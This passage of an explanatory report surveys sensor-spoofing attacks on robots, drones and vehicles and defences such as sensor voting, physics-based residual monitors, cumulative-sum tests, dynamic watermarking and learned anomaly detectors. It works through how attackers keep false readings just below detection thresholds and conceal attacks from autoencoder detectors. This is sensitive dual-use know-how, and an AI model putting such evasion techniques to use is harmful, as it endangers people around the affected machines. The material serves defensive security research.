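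More recent work suggests that the weakness remains. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (December 2025) described an attacker who tracks the target's movements with a separate IMU and creates false GPS readings to match. These readings kept shifting the target's fused estimate even though the attacker did not know that estimate. To make the attack precise and stable, however, the attacker would also have to account for the shifts already caused.

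*The Ghost Navigator*, which tested Apollo's fusion software and two others, found that how much weight the filter gives GPS also depends on how the car is moving. The filter gives GPS more weight at high speed, for example, although spoofing a fast car is harder in practice. Testing a filter only on slow, steady drives could therefore miss the conditions in which it is weakest.

### When one attack reaches several sensors

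Extra sensors help most when an attack on one leaves the others intact. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of falsifying each of three sensors, and the agent uses the majority reading. If the chances are independent, the attacker falsifies two or more sensors only about 0.03% of the time. If whatever works on one sensor works on all three, the chance is still 1%, and the two extra sensors add no protection. Marzullo explicitly assumes that the sensors fail independently.

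An attack that deceives one sensor is likely to deceive identical ones too, since units of the same accelerometer model behaved alike in Trippel and colleagues' tests. Three copies of a vulnerable accelerometer on one circuit board would probably all respond to the same tone, and their agreement would make the false reading look reliable.

Different sensors can also contain similar parts and share wiring. Xiao and colleagues list weaknesses in amplifiers, filters and converters, which most sensors contain whatever they measure. An attacker might also reach several sensors through a shared power supply. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe an experiment in which researchers injected voice commands into a charging phone through its power wiring from up to ten metres away. That experiment targeted one phone, so it does not show that an attacker could make several sensors report the same false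 event.

The fusion software is a single point of failure, because a drone's other sensors cannot help once the software that combines them has stopped. *ConfuSense* demonstrated an attack on drones that sends false configuration messages to a sensor. The attack could stall the entire Kalman filter and stop the control calculations, so that the drone crashed or strayed by more than 30 metres.

A scene attack can deceive the agent even when every sensor is correct. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, designed an object that misleads the recognition of camera, LiDAR and radar data at the same time. In tests on a real vehicle, two of these small objects continuously hid another vehicle from the perception system. The 2s condition offers no protection because s is zero. The false information arises in the models that interpret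 the readings, and a vote among three misled models gives the wrong answer.

### Identical or different sensors?

Identical sensors are easy to compare because they measure the same quantity with the same accuracy, so the robot can set a tight limit on how far their readings may differ. This works well for detecting random breakdowns and attacks that can reach only one sensor, such as a narrow laser beam aimed at one of several cameras.

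Using different types of sensor makes a shared weakness less likely, but their readings are harder to compare. Suppose the robot's LiDAR can locate it to within 10 centimetres and its GNSS receiver to within 3 metres. A false LiDAR position that is 2 metres off would still agree with GNSS, although it could put the robot in the road. Differences in what sensors can detect also cause false alarms. For example, a LiDAR may miss a glass door that an ultrasonic sensor detects, even though neither is under attack.

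One compromise is to combine sensors of the same type whose weaknesses differ, such as two accelerometers with different resonant frequencies. An attacker would then have to produce a suitable tone for each and make the false readings agree. This is harder than attacking identical parts, but Nashimoto and colleagues' combined attack suggests it is possible.

Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, describe fusion and redundancy as costly and ineffective against saturation. That seems too pessimistic when the sensors are of different types. A laser that saturates a robot's camera may leave its ultrasonic sensor working, so the robot can still detect a nearby wall, although it can no longer read a sign.

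A sensible design for the delivery robot would have at least three ways to measure anything that could cause a serious accident if measured wrongly, each using a different physical principle and separate power filtering. Doing this for every measurement would be expensive, and distance to obstacles probably deserves it more than the temperature of the parcel compartment.

### When two sensors disagree

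When two sensors disagree, the agent can tell that something is wrong, but without further information it can't tell which sensor is false. Averaging their readings is often the worst response. Suppose a robot needs 3 metres to stop, and its camera puts an obstacle 6 metres away while its ultrasonic sensor puts it at 2. The average is 4 metres, so the robot keeps going, even though it should already be braking if the ultrasonic reading is right.

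Marzullo suggests deciding in advance how each safety rule should handle uncertainty. In one example, a relief valve must open if any value in the pressure sensor's interval is above the limit, even though it may sometimes open unnecessarily. In another, a catalyst may enter a reaction vessel only if every value in the interval is above the minimum pressure. The delivery robot could likewise brake if either sensor reports an obstacle within 3 metres, but unlock its parcel compartment only if every position estimate places it at the customer's door. An attacker could still use the braking rule to delay the robot, but not to make it hit something.

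The robot should also record the disagreement. A Kalman filter normally smooths away small differences and discards large ones, and both responses can conceal an attack. IEEE Spectrum's *New security technology detects attacks on sensors* describes a Mitsubishi Electric detector for drones that instead compares the gyroscope with the combined accelerometer and magnetometer readings and treats an unusual difference as a sign of attack. In the takeover that Shen and colleagues found, the filter rejected one correct LiDAR position after another. When the filter keeps rejecting readings from a normally reliable sensor, the robot should therefore lower its confidence in its own estimate and slow down until another source, such as a prediction from its recent motion, can help resolve the conflict.

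## Can the physics of motion expose a false reading?

A robot can often detect a sudden false reading by comparing it with the motion its commands should have produced. These monitors have caught attacks on drones and small ground vehicles within a few tenths of a second. They are much weaker against an attacker who keeps every false reading close to the prediction, because the monitor has to tolerate some prediction error.

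Unlike voting among sensors, this check can work with a single sensor, since the prediction replaces a second one. But it covers only readings that depend on the robot's own movement. The delivery robot's motor commands determine how its speed should change, but not whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb.

### Predicting the next reading

The monitor starts from the last known state x(t) and the command u(t), and predicts the next state:

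x̂(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

This is the state equation of Fawzi and colleagues with a matrix B added for the effect of the command. As before, C converts the state into the reading that each sensor should give. The residual r is the difference between the actual reading y and that prediction:

r(t + 1) = y(t + 1) − C x̂(t + 1)

Suppose the delivery robot is 10 metres along a pavement, moving at 1 m/s, and its controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². A tenth of a second later it should be at about 10.1 metres and moving at 1.05 m/s. If the GNSS receiver reports 10.6 metres, the residual is half a metre.

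Engineers can derive the matrices from the laws of motion or fit them to recorded drives (system identification). Either way, the model omits factors such as a slope, a soft tyre or a gust of wind. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a vehicle with a perfect model would not need sensors. Some residual is therefore normal, and the monitor needs a threshold for how much to tolerate.

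### Errors too small to add up

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. The limit has to lie above the ordinary noise, so an error just below it can continue indefinitely. A cumulative-sum test also takes earlier residuals into account:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |r(t)| − b)

S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Designers set the allowance b slightly above the average size of a normal residual, so that S keeps falling back towards zero when nothing is wrong.

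Suppose the robot checks its speed sensor ten times a second, with b at 0.05 m/s and the threshold at 0.5 m/s. The table shows what happens if an attacker adds a constant error to the speed.

| Error in the speed | Time until the alarm | Error in the position estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m/s | 0.1 seconds | 6.5 cm at the alarm |
| 0.15 m/s | 0.6 seconds | 9 cm at the alarm |
| 0.06 m/s | 5.1 seconds | 31 cm at the alarm |
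| 0.05 m/s | Never | 3 m after one minute |

The smallest error, 0.05 m/s, does the most damage. Each reading adds 0.05 to S and the allowance subtracts 0.05, so S stays at zero while the position estimate drifts by 3 metres a minute. The calculation leaves out noise and assumes the robot has no other position sensor. A genuine LiDAR position would reveal the drift once the drift exceeded the LiDAR's error.

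An attacker who knows the settings can do slightly better by starting with one reading that is wrong by 0.55 m/s. This raises S to exactly 0.5, where it stays if every later error is 0.05 m/s, and adds only 5 centimetres to the drift. Over a long attack, lowering the threshold therefore achieves little, while halving b halves the drift. But b can't go below the average normal residual without causing a stream of false alarms, so the quality of the model limits how far the test can reduce the drift.

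Noise does not necessarily expose a false reading. An attacker who replaces the reading entirely can send the predicted value plus b, with no noise in it. An attacker who can only add an error to a noisy genuine reading has less room to avoid detection.

### Measuring the damage of undetected attacks

Detection rate is not a useful measure for an attack designed to stay below the alarm threshold, because the rate is zero at every setting. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes plotting the most damage an undetected attacker can do in a given time against the average time between false alarms. The attacker designs a new attack for each setting of the monitor. If two monitors both raise one false alarm a day, the better one lets an undetected attacker move the robot less.

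Urbina and colleagues applied the measure to a room-sized water-treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker falsified a level sensor to make a tank overflow, which required a gap of 0.3 metres between the real and reported levels. They ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. A monitor that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with a limit so tight that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative-sum test prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate, because it comes from only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. The cumulative-sum test's advantage is better established, since it also appeared in data from a working water utility and in simulations of a power grid.

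A better model also helped, mainly by delaying the damage. In another part of the plant, an undetected attacker could make the water acidic enough to damage equipment. This took under three minutes when the monitor used a linear model and more than five with the best non-linear model. Urbina and colleagues also found that a monitor could restrict an attacker further by predicting each signal partly from others that normally rise and fall with it, provided the attacker controlled only one of these signals.

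### Feedback follows a slow error

According to Xiao and colleagues, flight controllers mostly tolerate oscillations above about 5 Hz. The vehicle is too slow to follow each swing, so the corrections largely cancel out.

A slow error has the opposite effect, because the controller corrects for it as if it were real motion. Suppose the delivery robot's reported heading drifts to the right by 0.1 degrees a second. The controller steers left at the same rate to keep the reported heading straight. After a minute, the reported heading is still straight, but the robot is pointing 6 degrees to the left. Over the next 50 metres, that would take it about 5 metres sideways. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, describes how physical motion can amplify a failure before anything corrects it.

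Errors build up particularly quickly when a sensor measures a rate of change. A constant error in rotation rate produces an angle error that grows in proportion to time. A constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time, so an error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position estimate off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after a minute. Xiao and colleagues call this growth exponential, but growth from a constant error is slower than that.

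A better controller does not solve the problem of false readings. In a power-grid simulation, Urbina and colleagues compared a basic controller with one that also responds to accumulated past error. The second controller eventually cancelled the effect of an undetected attack on the equipment that carries out commands. But false sensor readings caused the same long-term harm with either controller, because both steer towards the value the sensor reports.

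### Monitors for drones and ground vehicles

*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best-known monitors of this type. It checks "control invariants", equations that relate a vehicle's commands to its motion. The equations depend on the vehicle's weight and shape as well as its control program, so those fitted to one drone predicted another drone's motion badly. The researchers used 20 recorded missions to fit the equations for each vehicle, although about five were enough for one drone.

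Tests of the monitor covered 11 combinations of vehicle and control program, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. The attacks falsified sensor readings, changed the signals to the motors or corrupted the control settings. The monitor detected every attack in 20 missions per combination, taking 0.2 seconds on average. It took longer to detect some attacks, such as false GPS positions on a rover (0.6 seconds) and a corrupted control setting on a drone (1.1 seconds).

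The monitor raised no false alarms in another 20 normal missions per combination, 220 in total, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one mission in 74 at the 95% confidence level. The researchers inserted the false data through software instead of using sound or radio signals, so they tested the monitor but not how hard the attack is to carry out.

The record was clean partly because the limits were wide. The monitor averages the squared error over a window of up to a few seconds and then starts again. On one real drone, the limit for the roll angle, which measures sideways tilt, was 91, so a steady error of about 9.5 degrees would just reach it.

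SAVIOR tries to reduce this tolerance in two ways. It replaces the linear model with the non-linear equations of flight, in which the sideways force on a drone depends on the sines and cosines of its angles. It also replaces the fixed window with a cumulative sum, so an attacker can't exploit the moment the window resets. Quinonez and colleagues installed it on a commercial drone and a small self-driving car, where it used about 5% and 2% of the processor's time.

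In the reported examples, SAVIOR detected false GPS positions on a drone after 0.2 seconds. On a car, it took 0.1 seconds to detect a camera attack that shifted the lane's apparent position by half a metre. SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks on the drone with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the method of Choi and colleagues needed a false-alarm rate of about 40% to detect as many.

That 40% is compatible with the earlier result of no false alarms because the two tests set the monitor's limits differently. Choi and colleagues chose limits that kept normal missions free of alarms, and their attacks produced errors far above those limits. Quinonez and colleagues tightened the limits until the older method caught nearly all of their own attacks, some of which were presumably subtler. They also chose the older method's window themselves, so the size of the gap between the methods is less certain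 than its direction.

Wind can undo some of SAVIOR's advantage. The real flights took place in little wind, and in a simulation a sudden gust set off false alarms. Adding wind-sensor readings to the model prevented them. Choi and colleagues found that their monitor's errors remained small in winds of up to 25 m/s. Their wider limits make false alarms from wind less likely, but they also let an attacker do more without being detected.

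### Attacks that stay below the threshold

Choi and colleagues accepted that an attacker might imitate normal motion closely enough to escape detection, but they expected this to be difficult because an outsider would not know the vehicle's internal state or planned route.

In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) gave the attacker more access, letting it run code on the vehicle and observe the vehicle's commands and motion. The attacker kept each manipulation within the limits of two monitors, one based on control invariants and the other on the residuals of a Kalman filter. The tests used drones and rovers, three of them real.

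The attacks typically pushed vehicles 8 to 15 metres off course on missions of 35 to 50 metres. The deviation reached 160 metres on a simulated flight of 5 kilometres. Neither monitor raised an alarm. Other attacks intermittently delayed the sensor data for less time than the monitoring window, and lengthened missions by 30% to 68%.

The monitors were weakest when a drone changed from one kind of flight to another. Their models fitted these transitions poorly, so the limits had to be wide enough to allow for the errors. Attacks timed for landing crashed the real drones in 8 of 15 missions. When Dash and colleagues simulated a rover with the much tighter limits that Choi and colleagues had published for one model, the deviation fell to 4 metres on a 50-metre mission.

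These results show that the monitors give little protection once an attacker is running code on the vehicle, but they do not show that someone with a loudspeaker could defeat them. An outsider may still need less inside knowledge than Choi and colleagues assumed. Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022) demonstrated in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks* that an attacker can use a machine's visible movements as feedback instead of reading its internal data. The December 2025 work on GPS spoofing with an external IMU likewise matched false positions to the target's actual motion.

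SAVIOR was designed partly to counter stealthy attacks, and Quinonez and colleagues tested it and the older monitor with attacks designed for each. In one simulation, they falsified a drone's altitude for 20 seconds. With the older monitor, the drone crashed without an alarm. With SAVIOR, its altitude changed slowly, and it returned to the right height when the attack ended. SAVIOR is therefore an improvement against short attacks, but it limits only the speed of the drift, not the total distance, so a longer attack could still exploit the allowance in the cumulative sum.

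Dash and colleagues suggested limits that change with what the vehicle is doing, so that the wide limits needed for landing would not apply in steady flight. They also proposed varying the length of the monitoring window to make delays harder to hide. They built neither defence. Variable limits would help most between take-off and landing, although an attacker could still wait for a transition. Alternatively, a predictor trained on data might follow the real motion more closely, but it would have the weaknesses of learned detectors.

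### Secret variations in the commands

Choi and colleagues also suggested that the vehicle could expose an imitator by occasionally changing its control settings and making a few manoeuvres that the attacker could not predict. Dynamic watermarking runs a similar test continuously. The controller adds a small random variation to each command and checks that the sensor readings reflect it. This resembles PyCRA's random silences, except that the challenge is the robot's own movement.

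This is particularly useful against replayed data. Suppose an attacker records the robot's speed readings during an ordinary drive and plays them back during a similar one. The old readings obey the laws of physics and may match today's commands well enough to pass a residual test. But they contain the variations from the earlier drive, which are unrelated to today's.

For example, the controller could secretly add or subtract 2 cm/s at random each time it issues a speed command. The monitor takes each reading's deviation from the intended speed and reverses its sign whenever the controller subtracted. These values average 2 cm/s if the readings are genuine and the robot responds immediately, but zero if the readings are replayed. With noise of 10 cm/s in each reading, the average of 400 readings has a typical error of 10/√400 = 0.5 cm/s, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart.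 Collecting that many readings takes 40 seconds at ten readings a second.

Satchidanandan and Kumar (2017), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, proved a more general result. In its simplest form, the system has one state:

x(t + 1) = a x(t) + g[u(t) + e(t)] + w(t)

Here a and g are known numbers, u is the ordinary command, e is the secret variation and w is random disturbance. If z is the state that the sensor reports, the controller makes two checks over a long period:

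1. The average square of z(t + 1) − a z(t) − g[u(t) + e(t)] should equal the variance of w.
2. The average square of z(t + 1) − a z(t) − g u(t) should equal the variance of w plus g² times the variance of e.

Let v be what a false report adds to the disturbance. The report passes the first check only if v cancels part of w on average, because otherwise the total would be too large. Passing both checks also requires v to be uncorrelated with e. Even an attacker who can see the true state sees only the sum of g·e and w and can't separate them, so any v that cancels part of w is also correlated with e. A false report can therefore pass both checks only if the average of v² approaches zero.

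The proof allows the attacker to know the model, the control rule and the statistics of the noise. It assumes that the motors carry out commands as issued, that the secret variations stay secret, that the model is exact and linear, and that the disturbances are independent and normally distributed. Its result applies to checks that continue indefinitely, but a real robot has to decide within a limited time, and its disturbances change when it moves from tarmac to gravel. The robot must therefore tolerate some mismatch, which again lets an attacker make small changes to the readings without being detected.

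Even the ideal result allows lasting errors in quantities such as position, where a = 1 and an error does not fade by itself. A single false jump of 3 metres produces a large v only once. Its contribution to the average becomes negligible over a long enough period, but the reported position stays 3 metres wrong. A cumulative-sum test would catch that jump immediately, so the two methods complement each other.

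If sound adds a constant error to a genuine rotation reading, the secret variations remain in the reading, so the simple comparison of signs does not detect the attack. Detection then depends on the average-square checks, which require an accurate estimate of the normal disturbance.

Watermarking makes control less precise, because the robot deliberately departs from the best command. In the speed example, doubling the variation to 4 cm/s would cut the detection time from 40 seconds to 10, but it would quadruple the average squared speed error that the watermark adds. A variation of 2 cm/s moves the delivery robot by only 2 millimetres in a tenth of a second. That hardly matters on a pavement, but it could spoil a weld or a surgical operation.

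## How do learned anomaly detectors work, and what do they miss?

A learned anomaly detector needs no new hardware or hand-written equations of motion, and it may catch attacks that nobody anticipated. However, it learns what readings usually look like, so it tends to miss false readings that look normal. Some detectors that did well on recordings have done much worse on devices in use.

### Rebuilding or forecasting normal readings

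An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it on normal readings until it rebuilds them closely, which it can do only by learning how the readings vary together. It rebuilds unusual combinations badly, and the average squared error becomes the alarm score:

score = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is one of n readings and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt version.

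Suppose the delivery robot's wheels are half a metre apart. Its rotation rate in radians per second is then twice the difference between its wheel speeds in metres per second. An ideal network that compresses the two wheel speeds and the gyroscope reading into two numbers would give these results:

| Situation | Left wheel, right wheel, gyroscope | Rebuilt as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine left turn | 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 | 0 |
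| Straight ahead, false rotation | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Straight ahead, false rotation and false right wheel | 1.0, 1.45, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.45, 0.9 | 0 |

The network detects the false rotation because it doesn't fit the wheel speeds. If the attacker also falsifies one wheel speed to match, the readings look like a normal left turn and the anomaly score falls to zero.

An engineer could have written this rule by hand. Learning is more useful when nobody knows the rule, for example how motor current, vibration and temperature vary together on different surfaces.

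A forecasting network instead predicts the next reading from recent ones and uses the prediction error as the score. This error is like the residual in a physics-based monitor, except that the network learns its model from recordings. A slow attack can mislead the network because each false reading becomes part of the history it uses for the next forecast.

### Distance from known inputs, and examples of attacks

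For camera images, a detector can use the features that a vision model has already computed, which are lists of numbers describing what the model found in the image. One method measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest stored examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the features z are from the normal average μ, allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

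D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes that variation. With a single feature, D² is the squared distance from the average divided by the variance. A value 2 units from the average scores 16 if the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but 1 if the standard deviation is 2.

Detectors that measure an input's distance from normal data work best when an attack looks very different from that data. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, a nearest-neighbour detector averaged an AUROC of at least 0.94 against every type of printed patch, but only 0.78 and 0.71 on the two models when the attack showed a natural-looking second robot arm.

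A classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal and attacked data. It can identify the type of attack, which helps the robot choose a response, but it may not recognise an attack that differs from its examples. Xiao and colleagues describe the combinations of physical signals that can compromise a sensor as virtually infinite, so no training set could include them all. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) argues that engineers can't collect representative examples of attacks that slowly shift a drone's position, because attackers adapt the drift to the mission or the defence. Both are reasons to train on normal data alone.

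### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually run the detector on normal data held out from training and choose a threshold that few of the scores exceed. If those scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a threshold of 17 gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Any attack that scores below 17 goes undetected.

If the robot moves from smooth pavement to cobblestones and the average normal score rises to 14, the same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 16%. Rain on the camera or a worn tyre could have a similar effect. Raising the threshold to 21 would bring the rate back to 1% but would also let larger attacks through.

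Retraining on data from the new conditions avoids that loss, though collecting the data takes time. A robot could automatically retrain its detector on recent readings, but an attacker who changed those readings slowly enough could train the detector to accept false values as normal.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* also presents a check that combines image features with the robot's joint positions. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9 in simulation when the lighting and backgrounds changed, without retraining. But a high AUROC doesn't show whether the original threshold would still give the same false-alarm rate.

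### SDI, a detector for phone motion sensors

*Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2020) describes two software defences for the gyroscope and the magnetometer, which the researchers tested on phones and a small sensor board. They distinguish "rocking" attacks, which corrupt the readings, from "rolling" attacks, which replace them with values the attacker chooses.

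The first defence, SDI-1, monitors one sensor at a time. It calculates simple statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread of the readings over a few seconds, and passes them to a decision tree, which classifies them through a series of yes-or-no tests. For each phone, the researchers collected 500 normal recordings per sensor while someone walked, ran, shook the phone or left it on a table or in a pocket. They also recorded 500 sound attacks on the gyroscope and 500 magnetic-field attacks on the magnetometer.

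The first version of the detector was highly accurate on stored recordings, but on a live phone it produced many false alarms and missed many attacks. It combined the gyroscope's three axes into a single magnitude, which made some attacks look like ordinary movement. After the researchers calculated the gyroscope statistics separately for each axis, live accuracy on two phones ranged from 97.6% to 99.1% across the two sensors. The tests used the same kinds of attack as the training data, and the attacker did not adapt to the detector.

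The version trained only on normal data was best suited to unknown attacks, but it also most needed a large training set. Its offline accuracy was 99% on the Galaxy S5, compared with 72% on the Nexus 5X and 75% on the Galaxy S6, for which the researchers had less data.

SDI-1 can't detect rolling attacks, because an attacker who controls the readings can replay genuine ones. The second defence, SDI-2, therefore compares the two sensors. When a phone rotates at a rate ω, the surrounding magnetic field B appears to rotate the opposite way:

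dB/dt = −ω × B

For example, if the phone turns at 0.5 radians per second around an axis at right angles to a field of 40 microtesla, the magnetometer reading should change by 20 microtesla per second. If the reading stays constant while the gyroscope reports this turn, one of the sensors is wrong. The equation is known from physics, so only the alarm threshold comes from data. This check misses a false rotation around the direction of the field, because the expected change in the magnetometer reading is then zero.

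SDI-2's live accuracy was between 97% and 99% on the two phones and 95.7% on the sensor board. Its accuracy on recordings from an iPhone was much lower, at 74.4%. To simulate rolling attacks, Tharayil and colleagues paired gyroscope and magnetometer readings from different sessions. This tests the detector against an attacker who controls one sensor, but not against one who can make the two sensors' readings agree.

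Both defences used few resources. Detection took about a second with a one-second window, almost all of it spent collecting readings. The researchers estimated that running the defence continuously on an idle Galaxy S5 would drain the battery 1.6 minutes sooner. A one-second delay matters more for a robot, since the delivery robot would travel a metre in that time at walking pace. On the sensor board, SDI-1 reached 98% accuracy with a 5-millisecond window.

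### From one app to all of Android

SDI protected only apps that included it. Hershkovitz and Oren, in *Engineering Sensor Spoofing Protection into the Android Operating System*, moved the defence into Android itself, so that existing apps would receive protected readings without modification. Of the ten popular apps they tested, eight worked normally and one, a compass, sometimes showed out-of-date values. The tenth failed, but it also failed on the unmodified system.

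Their system, SDIOS, uses autoencoders instead of a decision tree. The training data came from 82 volunteers who each did seven one-minute activities, such as climbing stairs, typing and playing a game. SDIOS converts each series of gyroscope readings into a square image in which every point combines the readings from two moments. If x is a reading scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the point for moments i and j is:

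xᵢxⱼ − √(1 − xᵢ²) √(1 − xⱼ²)

Four autoencoders then rebuild the images, one for each axis and one for the overall magnitude. The average score was about 0.02 for normal readings and 0.07 under attack, and Hershkovitz and Oren set the threshold at 0.027. On their recordings, SDIOS detected 84% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2%. They appear to have chosen the threshold using the same recordings, which would inflate the results.

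The live results were much worse. The attacks used sound to corrupt the gyroscope, without controlling its values or trying to evade the detector. Hershkovitz and Oren report accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and the share of attacks detected. Together, these figures imply the false-alarm rates in the last column:

| Live test | Attacks detected | Implied false-alarm rate |
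|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 3T, test 1 | 75% | 8% |
| OnePlus 3T, test 2 | 47% | 35% |
| LG G2 | 43% | 58% |
| OnePlus 7 Pro, test 1 | 67% | 37% |
| OnePlus 7 Pro, test 2 | 75% | 20% |

On the LG G2, SDIOS raised an alarm more often for normal readings than for attacked ones, which is worse than guessing. Hershkovitz and Oren blame the small amount of training data and the narrow range of activities. They do not consider the result a fundamental limit, because other studies have achieved higher accuracy. Their explanation is plausible, but SDI-1 had also failed its first live test, so accuracy on stored recordings is weak evidence that a detector is ready for use.

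SDIOS normally withholds suspicious readings from apps, so a false alarm deprives an app of genuine data. Developers can avoid this by modifying their apps to receive a trust value with each reading and choose whether to use it. SDIOS also increased the power consumption of apps that use sensors heavily by up to three times. It delayed readings by an average of 3 milliseconds on a newer phone and 7 on an older one, where some delays exceeded 20 milliseconds. The system ran on the phone's main processor, and Hershkovitz and Oren expect a graphics or AI chip to reduce both the power consumption and the delays.

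### Attackers who make false data look normal

Image researchers learned early on that detectors could fail against attackers who know about them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors of adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use. The signs they looked for turned out not to be inherent in adversarial examples.

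That work contributed to the stricter testing standards of 2018 and 2019, but many later detectors were still tested only against fixed attacks. Meanwhile, engineers were applying similar networks to sensor readings from factories and water systems, where an attacker has to make many related measurements look normal over time.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) used two datasets to test whether attackers could do this. BATADAL came from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and contained a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI came from a real test plant in Singapore and contained 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. The researchers used readings from 82 of the plant's sensors.

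Researchers trained an autoencoder on the normal data from each of two datasets, BATADAL and WADI. It detected 60% of the attacked moments in BATADAL and 68% in WADI, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in both. The researchers then altered the reported readings to hide the same attacks. One attacker knew the detector and adjusted the readings until the alarm score fell. Another knew only that the plant used deep learning, and trained its own autoencoder to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones.

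| Sensors the attacker controls | Knows the detector? | Detected in BATADAL | Detected in WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no concealment) | – | 60% | 68% |
| All | No | 14% | 31% |
| All | Yes | 14% | 7% |
| Those on one controller | No | 34% | 36% |
| Those on one controller | Yes | 34% | 12% |

Changing 4 of the 82 WADI sensors reduced detection to 12%. An attacker who didn't know the detector but controlled every sensor reduced detection to 24% after learning from only 16 hours of normal WADI readings. The same method worked against two other kinds of neural network on BATADAL.

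Replaying old readings hid attacks only when the attacker controlled nearly every sensor. Replaying all the sensors reduced detection to zero in BATADAL and to 7% in WADI. But when the attacker replayed fewer than 40 of BATADAL's 43 sensors, detection generally rose above its original level, because the old readings did not fit the current ones. The autoencoder had therefore learned real relationships between the sensors, which made a crude attack harder.

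Erba and colleagues also tried the attacks on the working plant. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the attacker didn't conceal them, and none when the attacker did. The attacker in these tests could set reported values exactly, as an intruder in a robot's internal network might. Someone shaking a gyroscope with sound has much less control, so the results are weaker evidence of how well a detector would work against acoustic attacks.

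### From a strong detector to a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) helps explain why image detectors kept failing. Its proof concerns a detector that either names what is in an image or rejects the image. The detector is robust at distance ε if it names the original image correctly and, for every version changed by at most ε, either gives the same name or rejects it.

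Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. An attacker changes an image x by at most ε/2, which produces x̂.
2. The classifier gives x̂ to the detector. If the detector names it, the classifier uses that name.
3. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
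4. It must find one, because the original x is within that distance and the detector accepts it.
5. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's name for it is correct.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Searching every nearby image would take a robot far too long, but the construction is still useful for checking claims about detectors because it needs no additional training data. The best evidence available to Tramèr suggested that lack of data limited robust classifiers more than lack of computing power did. A detector that implied a far better classifier than anyone had built was therefore more likely to have been tested against weak attacks than to be a breakthrough.

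Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier much better than the best then known. For example, one detector's reported accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

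The result does not rule out useful detectors. It works in reverse too, so a classifier robust at ε/2 can become an impractically slow detector robust at ε. Detection may therefore tolerate changes about twice as large as classification can. The proof does not cover printed patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't behave like a distance. It also has little bearing on attacks that cause large, obvious changes, such as many of the acoustic attacks on the phones. The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison received only an image, whereas a robot's detector may also have an independent measurement that the attacker can't change.

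### Recent tests on drones, vehicles and robots

*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) reports some of the strongest results for a learned classifier. The classifier examines 20 consecutive messages containing sensor data and commands, and labels them as normal or as one of four attacks. Of these, only GPS spoofing is a sensory attack. The other three interfere with commands or communications.

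The classifier was 98% accurate and took about a quarter of a second to detect an attack. Running it on a small onboard computer raised power use from 2.75 to about 5.1 watts. But the training and test data came from the same five scenarios, each flown ten times, and the attacks were not designed to evade the classifier.

The classifier's 98% score is probably an improvement on a baseline of about 81%, not the 20% expected from random guesses among five labels. Some poorly trained versions scored 80.77%, with an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of cases found) of 0.7218. A model that always gave the same answer would get exactly these scores if that answer were right 80.77% of the time. Tufekci and Tunc also rejected a version that scored 100% because they expected it to fail on new data, so they did not treat a high score on this test as proof that a detector would work elsewhere.

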